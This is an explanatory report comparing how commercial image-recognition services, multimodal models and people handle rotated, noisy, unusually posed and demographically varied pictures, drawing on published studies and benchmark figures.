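Turning the patch moves the four totals down one place, and the last moves to the top. The network therefore still detects the edge, and the order of the totals shows its direction. If a later layer keeps only the largest total, it gets 3 in both cases, so the result is invariant to the turn. This follows from the arithmetic, so the network doesn't need training on rotated pictures to do it.

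The network has to compute four totals for each filter instead of one, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can use fewer distinct filters. The guarantee also covers only quarter turns. Handling a 30° tilt would require more copies, and software would have to blend pixels to make them.

Azulay and Weiss warn that built-in invariance may also reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs when a collection has a strong photographer's bias. If nearly all pictures are upright, direction is a useful clue, because a blue area at the top is probably sky and one at the bottom is more likely to be water. A fully invariant network cannot use that clue, so a provider whose customers mostly send upright pictures might reasonably decide against built-in invariance.

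Tuggener and colleagues proposed handling the rotation in a separate module that works with existing networks of both kinds. Averaged over three collections of pictures and several networks, their method identified 74.3% of rotated pictures correctly, compared with 62.6% for augmentation. (Their abstract calls these figures errors, but they only make sense as accuracies, since the higher figure is presented as the better one.)

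They also attached the trained module to a ready-made model that outlines objects in photographs. On rotated photographs, the overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones rose from 32.7% to 55.2%. So a provider could add such a module without retraining its main model, although the module takes time to train and run.

### How people recognise turned objects

Turning a picture mainly slows people's recognition of what it shows. In *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, Jolicoeur (1985) asked 16 students to name drawings of 36 objects as fast as they could. Each student saw every object at six angles, 60° apart. The first time they saw an object, they took steadily longer to name it the further it was turned from upright.

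The delay shrank with practice, but the improvement didn't carry over to new objects. People seem to learn particular turned objects rather than rotation in general, much as networks do with augmentation. Unlike networks, though, people can usually name a turned object they have never practised on, given a little more time.

Jolicoeur suggested that people turn the object upright in their minds. In another experiment, he had people decide whether a rotated object would face left or right if it were upright, a task that probably requires such mental rotation. Up to 120°, the delay grew with the angle at the same rate as in the naming task.

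A later experiment by Lawson and co-authors, however, suggests that people don't use mental rotation to name objects. They made the object turn, or appear to turn, while people looked at it. This changed how quickly people decided between left and right but not how quickly they named the object. If naming relied on mental rotation, the motion should have affected it as well. How people recognise turned objects therefore remains uncertain.

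*The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks* (Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compared people with six popular image classifiers on pictures from ten categories of tools, altered in 17 ways. None of the alterations substantially impaired people's recognition, but nearly all of them harmed nearly every classifier's performance, often severely. Classifiers trained on altered pictures did better but still made errors.

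These findings describe the alterations as a group and do not measure the effect of rotation alone. Mueller and colleagues' most useful result for a customer is that people expected the classifiers to make errors similar to human ones. Human errors were mostly confusions about function, which would include mistaking one tool for another with a similar use. A customer who shares that expectation has no reason to test a service on pictures that people find easy.

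### Does limited viewing time make the comparison fairer?

Most networks process a picture in a single pass, whereas a person can keep looking. To test how much this matters, Ollikka and colleagues showed 24 people computer-generated pictures of everyday objects without backgrounds and asked them to choose between two names for each. Half the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by a flickering pattern that interrupts further processing in the brain. Everyone later saw the same pictures with no time limit. Five vision networks took the same test, in which guessing would score 50%.

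| | Upright objects | Turned objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Vision networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With no time limit, people recognised turned objects as well as upright ones, taking two seconds on average. When they saw an image for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the networks. This suggests that early visual processing in people has much the same difficulty with turned objects, and that later processing overcomes it. Signals passing back and forth between brain areas may explain this, and a single-pass network cannot imitate that process, but Ollikka and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

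The selection of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage. Of the 96 pictures of turned objects, 45 were included because another network, EfficientNet, had misidentified them. On the other 51, the five networks averaged 80%, while people with no time limit got nearly everything right, so the selection explains only part of the gap.

Most of the objects were also rotated in depth, which can hide important parts, so the figures probably overstate how much trouble a person would have recognising a sideways photograph at a glance, though there is likely to be some. *The effect of prior experience on recognition thresholds for plane-disoriented pictures*, by Lawson and Jolicoeur, measured how long people needed to see a drawing to recognise it, and found that in-plane rotation made recognition less efficient. *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation* (2016) compared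 networks with rapid human vision and found that both had the most trouble with rotation in depth, followed by changes in size, in-plane rotation and changes in position.

Limiting people to 40 milliseconds is reasonable for a scientist comparing a network with one stage of human vision. It makes less sense for a company deciding whether a service can replace staff who sort photographs, because the staff can look for two seconds and turn the picture. The gap is not inevitable for models, either. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a multimodal model that Google released in 2024, scored 97.7% on the turned objects, although other multimodal models of the time did far worse.

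Even when people and networks had similar scores, they failed on different pictures. The networks tended to make the same errors, often because of a misleading detail. For example, all five mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs resemble matches. Most people who saw it for 40 milliseconds chose correctly. If commercial services also share errors, sending a doubtful picture to a second service will catch fewer errors than showing it briefly to a person.

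## How do commercial services perform on rotated pictures?

Rotating a picture can have almost no effect on a commercial service's answers or ruin most of them, depending on the model and the task. In 2019 Google's labelling service lost most of its high-scoring labels when researchers rotated street photographs by large angles. By 2025 Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's multimodal models, read sideways and upside-down receipts almost as well as upright ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro read them much worse.

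### Google Cloud Vision in 2019

In *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images*, Apte, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested Google Cloud Vision on 100 street-view photographs. They submitted each photograph upright, then rotated it counter-clockwise in 3° steps through a full circle, about 12,000 requests in all, and recorded the labels and confidence scores. The service returned fewer high-scoring labels after small rotations, and most of the upright photograph's high-scoring labels were missing after large ones.

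One photograph's top label was "Landmark" when upright and "Architecture" when turned by 120°. Another's changed from "Metropolitan area" to "Architecture" at 315°. "Architecture" is probably true of both photographs but vaguer, as "Animal" was for Geitgey's geese. A customer searching a collection for landmarks would no longer find the first photograph.

### An index of lost labels

Apte and colleagues devised a similarity index to measure the change. Each label for the upright picture gets a weight in proportion to its confidence score, and the weights add up to 100. A label counts at full weight if the altered picture gets the same label with an equal or higher score, proportionately less if the score is lower, and zero if the label is missing. The index is the sum of these values, and the percentage error is 100 minus the index.

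In the worked example, the original picture has eight labels whose scores total 497. "Font" scores 78, so its weight is 78 ÷ 497 × 100 = 15.69. The altered picture gets the same label with a score of 71, so "Font" contributes 15.69 × 71 ÷ 78 = 14.28.

| Label | Original score | Weight | Altered picture's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Font | 78 | 15.69 | 71 | 14.28 |
| Line | 70 | 14.08 | 69 | 13.88 |
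| Symbol | 68 | 13.69 | 68 or more | 13.69 |
| Number | 63 | 12.68 | Missing | 0 |
| Angle | 61 | 12.28 | 56 | 11.27 |
| Logo | 53 | 10.66 | 53 or more | 10.66 |
| Brand | 53 | 10.66 | Missing | 0 |
| Black and white | 51 | 10.26 | Missing | 0 |
| Total | 497 | 100 | | 63.78 |

The index is 63.78, so the error is 36.22%. A shorter formula gives the same result. If *o* is a label's score for the original picture and *t* its score for the altered one (zero if the label is missing), then

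index = 100 × Σ min(*o*, *t*) ÷ Σ *o*

which here is 100 × 317 ÷ 497.

Missing labels account for 33.60 points of the error in this example, and lower scores for only 2.62. This makes the index sensitive to the threshold below which the service drops labels. If the threshold were 50, a fall in the score for "Black and white" from 51 to 50 would increase the error by 0.2 points. A fall to 49 would remove the label and increase the error by 10.26 points, although the score would be only one point lower.

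### What the index leaves out

The index measures agreement with the service's answer for the upright picture, whether or not that answer was right. It also counts a label as lost even when a new label means nearly the same thing. Apte and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that, as a result, some error remains even after they turn a picture upright again.

The index also doesn't penalise false labels. In AWS's sample answer, a picture of a lighthouse scores 98.5 for lighthouse, 79.2 for rock and 75.1 for sea. If a rotated copy got the same three labels and also "rocket" at 97, the index would be a perfect 100. If it got only "lighthouse" at 98.5, the index would be 39 and the error 61%, even though a customer looking for lighthouses would have lost nothing.

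Apte and colleagues' software put each turned photograph on a black background to keep its corners, then compared its labels with those of an upright photograph that had no such background. The black areas are unusual in themselves and may have caused the loss of some labels. When the researchers turned the photographs back and trimmed off the black, most of the labels returned, but this removed the rotation and the background together, so it doesn't separate their effects. Customers would also rarely send photographs at most of the tested angles. Phones and scanners mainly produce quarter and half turns, which make up three of the 119 turned positions in the test.

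Apte and colleagues published the average error at each angle in a graph, without giving the numbers. They warned that people could get indecent pictures past a filter by rotating them. That is plausible, but they tested labels for street scenes, and a service may use a different model to detect indecent pictures.

The test gives customers good evidence that rotation changed Google's labels in 2019, but only weak evidence of how often the new labels were wrong. Google may also have changed the service in the seven years since.

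### Rabbit or duck

A well-known drawing can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. In 2019 Janelle Shane, a research scientist in optics, gave it to Google Cloud Vision, which labelled it a rabbit. The service labelled it a duck when the drawing was at a different angle. According to Packt Hub, a technology news site, the data scientist Max Woolf then wrote a program that rotated the drawing and recorded the service's label at each angle, and he found that the label depended on the angle.

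Woolf suggested that Google had used few rotated pictures in training, or that the ducks and rabbits in its training pictures tended to face particular directions. Some Reddit users replied that the duck-rabbit drawing has no right answer, and one thought the service's ability to find both animals was a strength.

The test with the drawing does not reveal an error. The artist drew both animals, so a service that answered "rabbit" at every angle would not be more accurate. The test does show that orientation alone could change the service's answer from one animal to the other. Apte and colleagues' street photographs are more useful to a customer because rotating them does not change what they show.

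### Three questions about a turned picture

A multimodal model may answer one question about a picture well and another badly. Given the lighthouse photograph on its side, a customer could ask the model:

- to recognise the content, by describing what the photograph shows
- to name the rotation, by stating how far someone has turned the photograph
- to predict a rotation, by describing what the photograph would look like after a further half turn

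Most customers need only the first. Naming the rotation matters to customers who want the model to sort pictures by orientation or straighten them.

### Naming the rotation

RotBench, by Niu and colleagues, tests how well models identify how a photograph has been rotated. They took photographs from the web and cropped them square so that a picture's shape would not reveal its rotation. One person removed pictures that look much the same whichever way up they are, such as a table seen from directly above. If a picture had only subtle clues, three people tried to identify its rotation at all four orientations, and it was removed if at least two of them made a mistake.

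Niu and colleagues tested the most expensive models on 50 of the pictures with subtle clues. They showed each model every picture at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and asked it to pick one of those four angles, so guessing would score 25%. The instructions defined 90° as a quarter turn counter-clockwise.

| | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° | Average of the quarter turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
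| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 63% | 85% | 19% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 96% | 38% | 48% | 30% | 34% |

The models nearly always recognised an upright picture as upright. Most were fairly good at identifying half turns, but none could reliably identify a quarter turn.

A high score at one angle can be misleading. A model that answered "90°" for every sideways picture would get all the 90° pictures right and all the 270° ones wrong. GPT-4.1 came close to this when Niu and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. Its score rose from 63% to 88% at 90° but fell from 19% to 3% at 270°, so the average of the two changed little.

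GPT-5's errors on sideways pictures went beyond confusing left and right. In a separate test, Niu and colleagues told it that each picture had been turned a quarter one way or the other and asked which, and it was right 78% of the time. In the four-way test, again reasoning step by step, it correctly identified only 55% of the quarter turns. If its only difficulty had been telling left from right, the two scores should have been similar, so it must often have called sideways pictures upright or upside down. A customer who relied on GPT-5 to find sideways photographs would therefore have missed some of them.

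The gap between people and models is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences between models are less certain. With 50 pictures, each one is worth 2 percentage points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The human figures come from three computer science students, one of whom had also made the first selection of pictures. Removing pictures that people got wrong could have raised these figures further, but the effect was small because only two of the 52 doubtful pictures were removed.

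### Attempts to improve the answers

Niu and colleagues gave the models extra information, including a caption, boxes around the main objects and a map of how far away each part of the scene was. None of it helped consistently. One likely reason is that other models had produced this information from the rotated picture, and those models could make the same mistakes.

Gemini 2.5 Pro improved when it received four copies of the picture, each rotated a further 90°, with instructions to find the most familiar copy and use it to work out the original's rotation. Its score rose from 50% to 71% at 90° and from 40% to 74% at 270°. The method relies on what the models do best, recognising upright pictures. It gave mixed results for OpenAI's o3, which improved at 270° but got worse at 90°.

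The training described earlier helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that anyone can download, with upside-down pictures but not with quarter turns. The model learned from 1,000 photographs from another collection, and the share of upside-down pictures it recognised rose from 5% to about 80% after about 7,000 training examples. Niu and colleagues suggest that it failed on quarter turns because the part that converts pictures into tokens does not preserve enough information about direction. They did not test that explanation directly, and training a larger model, or training for longer, might give a different result.

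Identifying a rotation is even harder when the angle can be anything. Niu and colleagues rotated pictures by random angles and asked models for the number of degrees. Random guesses would be off by 90° on average. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was off by 61°, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B was off by 89°, about the same as guessing.

### Reading turned documents

A model that cannot tell how a page is rotated may still be able to read it. *Seeing Straight* (Goswami, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with several kinds of document, including 347 scanned receipts. The models had to copy out the text and were scored on the share of four items (company, date, address and total) they got right.

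Each model read the receipts upright, then in a mixed set spread evenly over the four orientations. A quarter of the mixed set was therefore still upright, which hides part of the damage. If a model reads those upright receipts as well as it reads upright receipts in general, its score on the turned ones is

(mixed score − 0.25 × upright score) ÷ 0.75

The last column of the table gives this estimate. Tesseract and docTR are free text-reading programs, included for comparison.

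| | All upright | Mixed orientations | Turned receipts only (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 46.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 36.1% | 29.1% | 26.8% |
| Tesseract | 49.1% | 24.1% | 15.7% |
| docTR | 64.5% | 15.6% | About 0% |

On rotated receipts, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost none of its accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about a third, and GPT-4o lost about a quarter. GPT-4o did worse than Tesseract even on upright receipts, so its results may reflect a poor fit for the task as much as any trouble with rotation. The multimodal models all coped better than docTR, which could hardly read a rotated receipt.

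Gemini 2.5 Flash was less dependable on other documents. Goswami and colleagues used an error score from 0 to 100, based on the number of changes needed to correct the model's text. On computer-generated English pages, Flash's score for words rose from 22.4 with all pages upright to 26.2 with pages in mixed orientations. The rise was about 5 points on the turned pages alone.

The angle made a much bigger difference. On book pages in 11 Indian languages, Flash's error score rose only from 26.3 to 27.2 when the pages were in the four usual orientations (upright, upside down or turned to either side). In another test, with pages at twelve angles 30° apart, it rose from 35.0 to 66.4. Two thirds of those pages were slanted rather than in one of the four usual orientations. Flash could therefore suit an office that scans some pages sideways but still do badly on photographs of pages rotated well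 away from those orientations. The test does not show how it handles tilts of a few degrees, which are more common in hand-held photographs.

### Does failing to name a rotation mean failing to recognise the content?

At least for text, a model's ability to name a picture's rotation does not reliably show how well it can read the rotated picture. Goswami and colleagues also asked the models to name the orientation of English documents, with four angles to choose from. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 39.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, yet it read rotated receipts almost as accurately as upright ones. GPT-4o named the orientation correctly 59.6% of the time but lost more accuracy reading rotated receipts, so a customer who chose between the two by their orientation scores would have picked the worse reader.

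One possible explanation is that the service straightens pages before the model receives them. Goswami and colleagues suggest that Flash has some internal way of handling rotation. If Google's software turned every page upright, the model would read them all well but also label them all upright, scoring 25% on naming the rotation. Flash's 39.6% is too high for that, but the software might straighten only some pages. Alternatively, the model might have learned to read sideways text without learning to report its direction. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both would produce good text from a turned page.

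Evidence on pictures of objects is consistent with this. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an earlier model, identified nearly all the rotated objects in the test by Ollikka and colleagues, although it only had to choose between two names for each.

A customer may ask where objects are as well as what they are, and rotation makes that question harder to answer. Niu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list how the objects in each RotBench picture were placed, such as the sky being above a mountain. They told it to describe the picture literally, so it should answer "left" if the sky was at the left edge. A quarter turn should therefore change every "above" and "below", but about a third of the relations GPT-4o gave for a sideways picture were the same as for the upright one.

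Some of that overlap is correct, because turning a picture does not change which objects are in front of others. But that is also true of a half turn, where only 16% of the relations matched, so GPT-4o probably often described a sideways scene as if it were upright. This would suit a customer who wants to know what the scene looked like to the photographer, but it would mislead one whose program uses the answer to find an object in the stored pixels.

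### Which way does the E point?

Sometimes a symbol conveys only a direction, as with an arrow on a sign. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested how models read direction using an eye chart for people who cannot read Roman letters. The chart has rows of the letter E, each with its arms pointing right, left, up or down, and the patient reports the direction.

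They uploaded six such charts, each with 61 Es, to the chat products of four companies. The Es all pointed the same way on four charts and in varying directions on the other two. Each product ran in its default "Fast" mode and in a slower "Thinking" mode. The study names the products only as GPT, Grok, Claude and Gemini, and its operators did not always record the exact version, so the scores apply to the products as they were at the time, not to any particular model.

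| | All charts, Fast | All charts, Thinking | Es pointing up, Fast | Es pointing up, Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% | 64.3% | 100% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% | 35.1% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% |

All four products did well on the ordinary E, which points right. In Fast mode, Claude scored 100% when the Es pointed down and 99.5% when they pointed left, but 0% when they pointed up, which it usually reported as down. An E that points up has been turned by 90° and one that points down by 270°, so Claude was mistaking one quarter turn for the opposite one. These are also the two turns that the models in RotBench did worst on. Gemini in Fast mode was nearly always wrong on charts where the Es did not point right, and its most common wrong answer was "right".

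In Fast mode, Claude scored 98.7% on the charts with varied directions. Unless those charts had hardly any Es pointing up, it could read upward Es correctly when Es pointing other ways were there for comparison, so its difficulty may not have been with the upward E itself. A test that used only mixed charts would have missed the problem, and one that used only upward Es would have made Claude look incapable of the task.

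Repeating the question would not have exposed these errors, and a customer who took consistent answers as a sign of quality would have been misled. Gemini was the least accurate product, with an overall accuracy of 43%, but it gave the same direction for every E in 96% of its Fast trials on the uniform charts.

More time to reason helped some products and not others. In Thinking mode, Grok's accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points, but the typical trial took 85 seconds instead of 8. GPT became slightly less accurate. The wording of the question also affected accuracy. Half the trials included a rule for working out which way an E points. In Fast mode, the rule raised Grok's accuracy by 24.9 points but lowered Claude's by 8.3 and Gemini's by 7.6.

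### Chat product or API

Business customers mostly send pictures through an API, which lets one program call another, and a company's model may behave differently there than in its chat product. Wasif and colleagues compared Claude's results in the chat product with earlier API results on the same charts. When the question included the rule, Claude scored 98.6% through the API but only 71.7% in the chat product's Fast mode. Nearly all of the difference came from the Es pointing up, which Claude read perfectly through the API.

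Neither the API nor the chat product was more accurate in general. With the rule, Claude was 27 points more accurate through the API, which the paper presents as a shortfall in the chat product. Without the rule, its accuracy was 50.1% through the API and about 80% in the chat product, where leaving out the rule raised the Fast score by 8.3 points.

The two sets of results may also come from different versions of Claude, and the companies may resize pictures or add instructions in only one of the routes. A customer should therefore test the route, mode and wording it will use.

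The study is also less precise than its total of 50,420 judgements makes it look. The 61 Es on a uniform chart are identical, and the products usually gave them all the same answer, so each upload of such a chart was effectively one judgement repeated 61 times. All the results also come from the same few charts. The 0% and 100% scores are too extreme to be sampling error, but they might change with a different font or a photograph of a real chart.

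### Predicting a rotation

*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out what a picture would show after a half turn without seeing it turned. Its main test uses 342 short strings of characters such as 6, 9, b and q, which become one another when upside down. For example, "6b" becomes "q9" because each character changes and their order reverses.

The tests covered nine small open models rather than commercial services. Most read the strings easily. MiniCPM-V 4.5, the best at predicting, read 95.3% of the original strings and 96.5% of the rotated ones but predicted only 21 of the 342 results (6.14%). Explaining the rule in the question did not help.

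The models may have scored well on reading without being able to read upside-down text, because each rotated string is also an ordinary upright string. Their low prediction scores seem to come from difficulty carrying out the rotation, not from a problem with vision. When Wang and colleagues typed the strings instead of showing pictures of them, no model predicted more than 3.22% correctly. A customer can avoid this difficulty by having ordinary software rotate the picture.

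Comparing two pictures may matter more in practice. In another test, Wang and colleagues showed the models a picture and four candidates, and asked which candidate was the same picture rotated 180 degrees. The best model scored 26.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A small model is therefore unlikely to detect, without help, that one photograph is an upside-down copy of another.

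## Which other ordinary pictures defeat these services?

Image-recognition services also fail on photographs that are the right way up. An object may be in an unusual place or pose. The picture may be noisy or blurred, or it may show people or household goods that were rare in the training pictures.

### Sheep on empty hillsides

In 2018 Microsoft's Azure service reported sheep in a photograph of a green hillside that had none. Janelle Shane, who later tested the duck-rabbit drawing, had enlarged the picture and checked every speck for sheep (*This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep*, 2018). The service reported sheep in every similar landscape she tried.

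Shane's explanation is that many of the training pictures labelled "sheep" also showed grassy hills. The label does not mark which part of the photograph is the sheep, so a network that links the word to treeless grass will get most of its training pictures right.

Programs also made the opposite error, failing to recognise sheep that looked unusual or were in unexpected places. They labelled sheep indoors as cats, sheep on leads as dogs, sheep painted orange as flowers, and goats in trees as birds or giraffes. It is unclear how many of these errors Microsoft's service made, because Shane collected most of her odd examples with another program, NeuralTalk2. She was also looking for funny mistakes, so her examples don't show how often such mistakes occur.

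*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on multimodal models by asking two kinds of question about the same pictures. One picture showed a baseball field with both a baseball bat and a vehicle in it. The easy question was whether it contained a bat, and the hard one was whether it contained a vehicle. Another showed a cow in the countryside, with no truck or sheep. The easy question was about a truck and the hard one about a sheep. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered all 50 easy questions correctly but only about 60% of the 50 hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. Three smaller open models did about as badly.

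Li and colleagues chose those hard questions by hand, so they may have picked unusually difficult ones. They then used software to produce 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs, half about objects that were present and half about objects that were not. GPT-5 answered 79% correctly. It missed 29% of the objects that were present and reported about 13% of those that were absent. (The paper's table implies 11% for the absent objects, but only 13% fits its overall scores.)

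The selection may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage, because its own answers determined which objects counted as unexpected. Li and colleagues gave it a list of the larger things in each photograph, but not the photograph itself, and asked whether a smaller object was likely to be there. They kept the objects it called unlikely. But Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that was not used in the selection, scored only one point higher.

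The unexpected objects also tended to be small, so Li and colleagues compared objects of similar size in their test and in an older one whose objects are more predictable. The table shows the share of objects that GPT-5 found in each test.

| Size of object | Older test | Unexpected objects |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 78% | 68% |
| Medium | 88% | 72% |
| Large | 94% | 84% |

Unexpected objects were harder to find at every size, so size does not explain the whole difference.

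A model that relies on context often makes a sensible guess. Suppose one office in 1,000 contains a toy train, and a blurry shape on a desk is 100 times as likely to appear in an office with a train as in one without. The shape raises the odds of a train from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9%, so "no train" is still the better answer. This reasoning works well on typical photographs but badly for a customer who wants to find things that are out of place, such as a suitcase on a railway track.

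### Objects in unusual poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested how well a network recognises familiar objects from any angle. They used detailed computer models of 30 objects found on or near roads, including a school bus and a fire engine, against a plain background. The network was Inception-v3, a Google network that anyone could download, rather than a commercial service. It recognised 83% of the objects in ordinary views. In random poses, it was right only 3.09% of the time for the median object.

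That figure overstates the effect of turning an object, because the random poses also varied the object's distance and its place in the frame. The object often looked small as a result, and the network's correct answers were mostly for objects close to the camera. Alcorn and colleagues did not test how many of the random pictures people could recognise.

Their other results are better evidence that the network was fragile. They found that turning an object by as little as 8° to 10° from a pose the network recognised could make it fail. The network's 97% error rate was for the whole range of random poses, but Gizmodo wrongly reported it as the rate for slight changes of position. Some errors had very high confidence scores, but errors usually scored lower than correct answers, with a median of 0.21 compared with 0.41.

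Abbas and Deny later tested 38 newer networks, keeping object size constant and turning each object around one axis at a time. Unusual poses lowered accuracy by 29.5 percentage points on average. The best network lost 14.5 points and the worst lost 45.5.

Changing an object's size as well as its pose made the results much worse, and the recognition rates roughly multiplied. If a network recognises 80% of turned objects and 70% of small ones, it should recognise about 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of objects that are both. A distant overturned car may therefore be much harder to recognise than separate tests of pose and size would suggest.

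The background mattered too. The best networks did better when the whole picture was turned than when only the object was, so a bus on its side on a level road was harder for them than a sideways photograph of an upright bus. Weaker networks did better when only the object was turned, probably because they relied more on recognising the background, which was still upright.

Abbas and Deny also used real videos that people made by walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy on these videos was only 5.2 points lower than on a standard set of photographs, and four networks trained on very large collections lost almost no accuracy. Walking around a chair shows it from behind but not from below, so a customer should expect more trouble with fallen or overturned objects than with ordinary changes of viewpoint.

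Among multimodal models, the results differed greatly by provider. Ollikka and colleagues, whose comparison of people and networks appears above, gave several models from 2024 the same choice between two names for each object:

| | Upright objects | Turned objects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
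| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Both Gemini models came close to the 98.9% that people scored with no time limit, while Claude 3 Opus did no better than guessing. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that seeing the two names may have helped multimodal models reconsider the picture, or that the models had learned from different data. A customer who asks "What is this?" does not give the model two names that include the right one, so even Gemini might do worse in ordinary use. The providers have also replaced all five models.

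### Noise, blur and small objects

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran tested Google's service on 7 April 2017 with 100 photographs from ImageNet (*Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, 2017). They added impulse noise, which covers a picture in specks by setting randomly chosen values to the minimum or maximum. They started with 5% of the values and raised the share in steps of 5 percentage points until the service returned completely different labels. This took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was enough for every photograph.

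The average noise level of 14.25% damages about 37% of the pixels. The noise affects each pixel's red, green and blue values independently, so the chance that all three are unchanged is 0.8575³ = 0.63. Hosseini and colleagues say people could still easily recognise the contents, but they did not test this with a group of viewers.

The service still gave some labels high scores after noise was added. One photograph of a gazelle originally received "Mammal" at 92% and "Gazelle" at 91%. With 10% noise, the labels became "Ecosystem" at 84%, "Leaf" at 65%, "Forest" at 64% and "Flower" at 57%. A customer who accepted every label above 80% would have accepted "Ecosystem" and had no label for the gazelle.

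Filtering the noisy picture before uploading it brought back "Mammal" and "Gazelle" at their original scores. The filter repaired damaged pixels using a weighted average of the pixels around them. It gave similar results on the other noisy photographs and on pictures of faces. Without filtering, the service failed to detect the faces once the noise reached 23.8% on average.

The filter worked because neighbouring pixels still held most of the information. Motion blur and heavy compression are harder to repair, because blur mixes neighbouring pixels and compression discards fine detail. Few phone photographs contain impulse noise at these levels. Hosseini and colleagues reported similar results for Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount and looks more like the grain in low-light photographs, but they gave no figures.

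Faults such as blur and bad framing still led multimodal models to make errors in 2025, as in the test with blind people's photographs of household products. Small objects also cause errors, because resizing leaves them with few pixels. Even in the older test of more predictable objects, GPT-5 missed 22% of the small objects but only 6% of the large ones. A customer might therefore get a better answer from a close-up than from a sharp photograph of the whole room.

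### Faces of darker-skinned women

Some companies used to sell services that labelled a face as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three of these services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, in April and May 2017. The study used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and together cover a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the study divided into lighter and darker halves.

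| Share of faces labelled wrongly | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(The paper defines these rates as the share of each predicted gender that was wrong, but its numbers fit together only as the share of each group's faces.)

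The services' overall accuracy, between 87.9% and 93.7%, hid how much worse they did on darker-skinned women. These women made up 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for more than 60% of each service's errors. Comparing results by skin tone alone or by gender alone would not have shown the full problem. Face++, for example, was slightly more accurate on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

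Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa to check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the results. Its 437 portraits were sharp and consistently lit, and they included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8%, 36.0% and 33.1%, close to those in the full test. Microsoft made no errors on the other three groups.

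This does not prove that the services reacted to skin tone itself. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that skin tone may go together with face shapes, or ways women present themselves, that were uncommon in the training pictures.

All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company. It also tested two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. Amazon's service mislabelled 31.37% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's mislabelled 22.50%.

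The contrast suggests that public criticism prompted the improvements, but it is not conclusive. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved as well. The three named companies also knew which portraits the first audit had used, and their services may not have improved as much on other photographs.

A later audit, *Saving Face* (2020), tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on several tasks, including estimating age and detecting smiles. With few exceptions, the services still did worst on darker-skinned people and on women. Earlier audits of gender labelling had covered Microsoft and Amazon but not Clarifai, which had notably larger gaps between groups on that task.

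In 2020, Google instead stopped returning gendered labels in Cloud Vision. This prevents wrong gender labels but does not make the service better at detecting or describing the people it used to mislabel.

### Soap and toothbrushes in poorer homes

Similar gaps appear in photographs without people. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from around the world that records each household's income. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was also about 15 percentage points higher for items photographed in the United States than for items photographed in Somalia or Burkina Faso.

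Some household objects look different from one home to another. Dish soap, for instance, may not come in a plastic bottle. Others look the same but have different surroundings, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. The second case resembles Shane's indoor sheep. A service that relies on sinks and tiles to recognise toothbrushes will do worse in homes without sinks and tiles.

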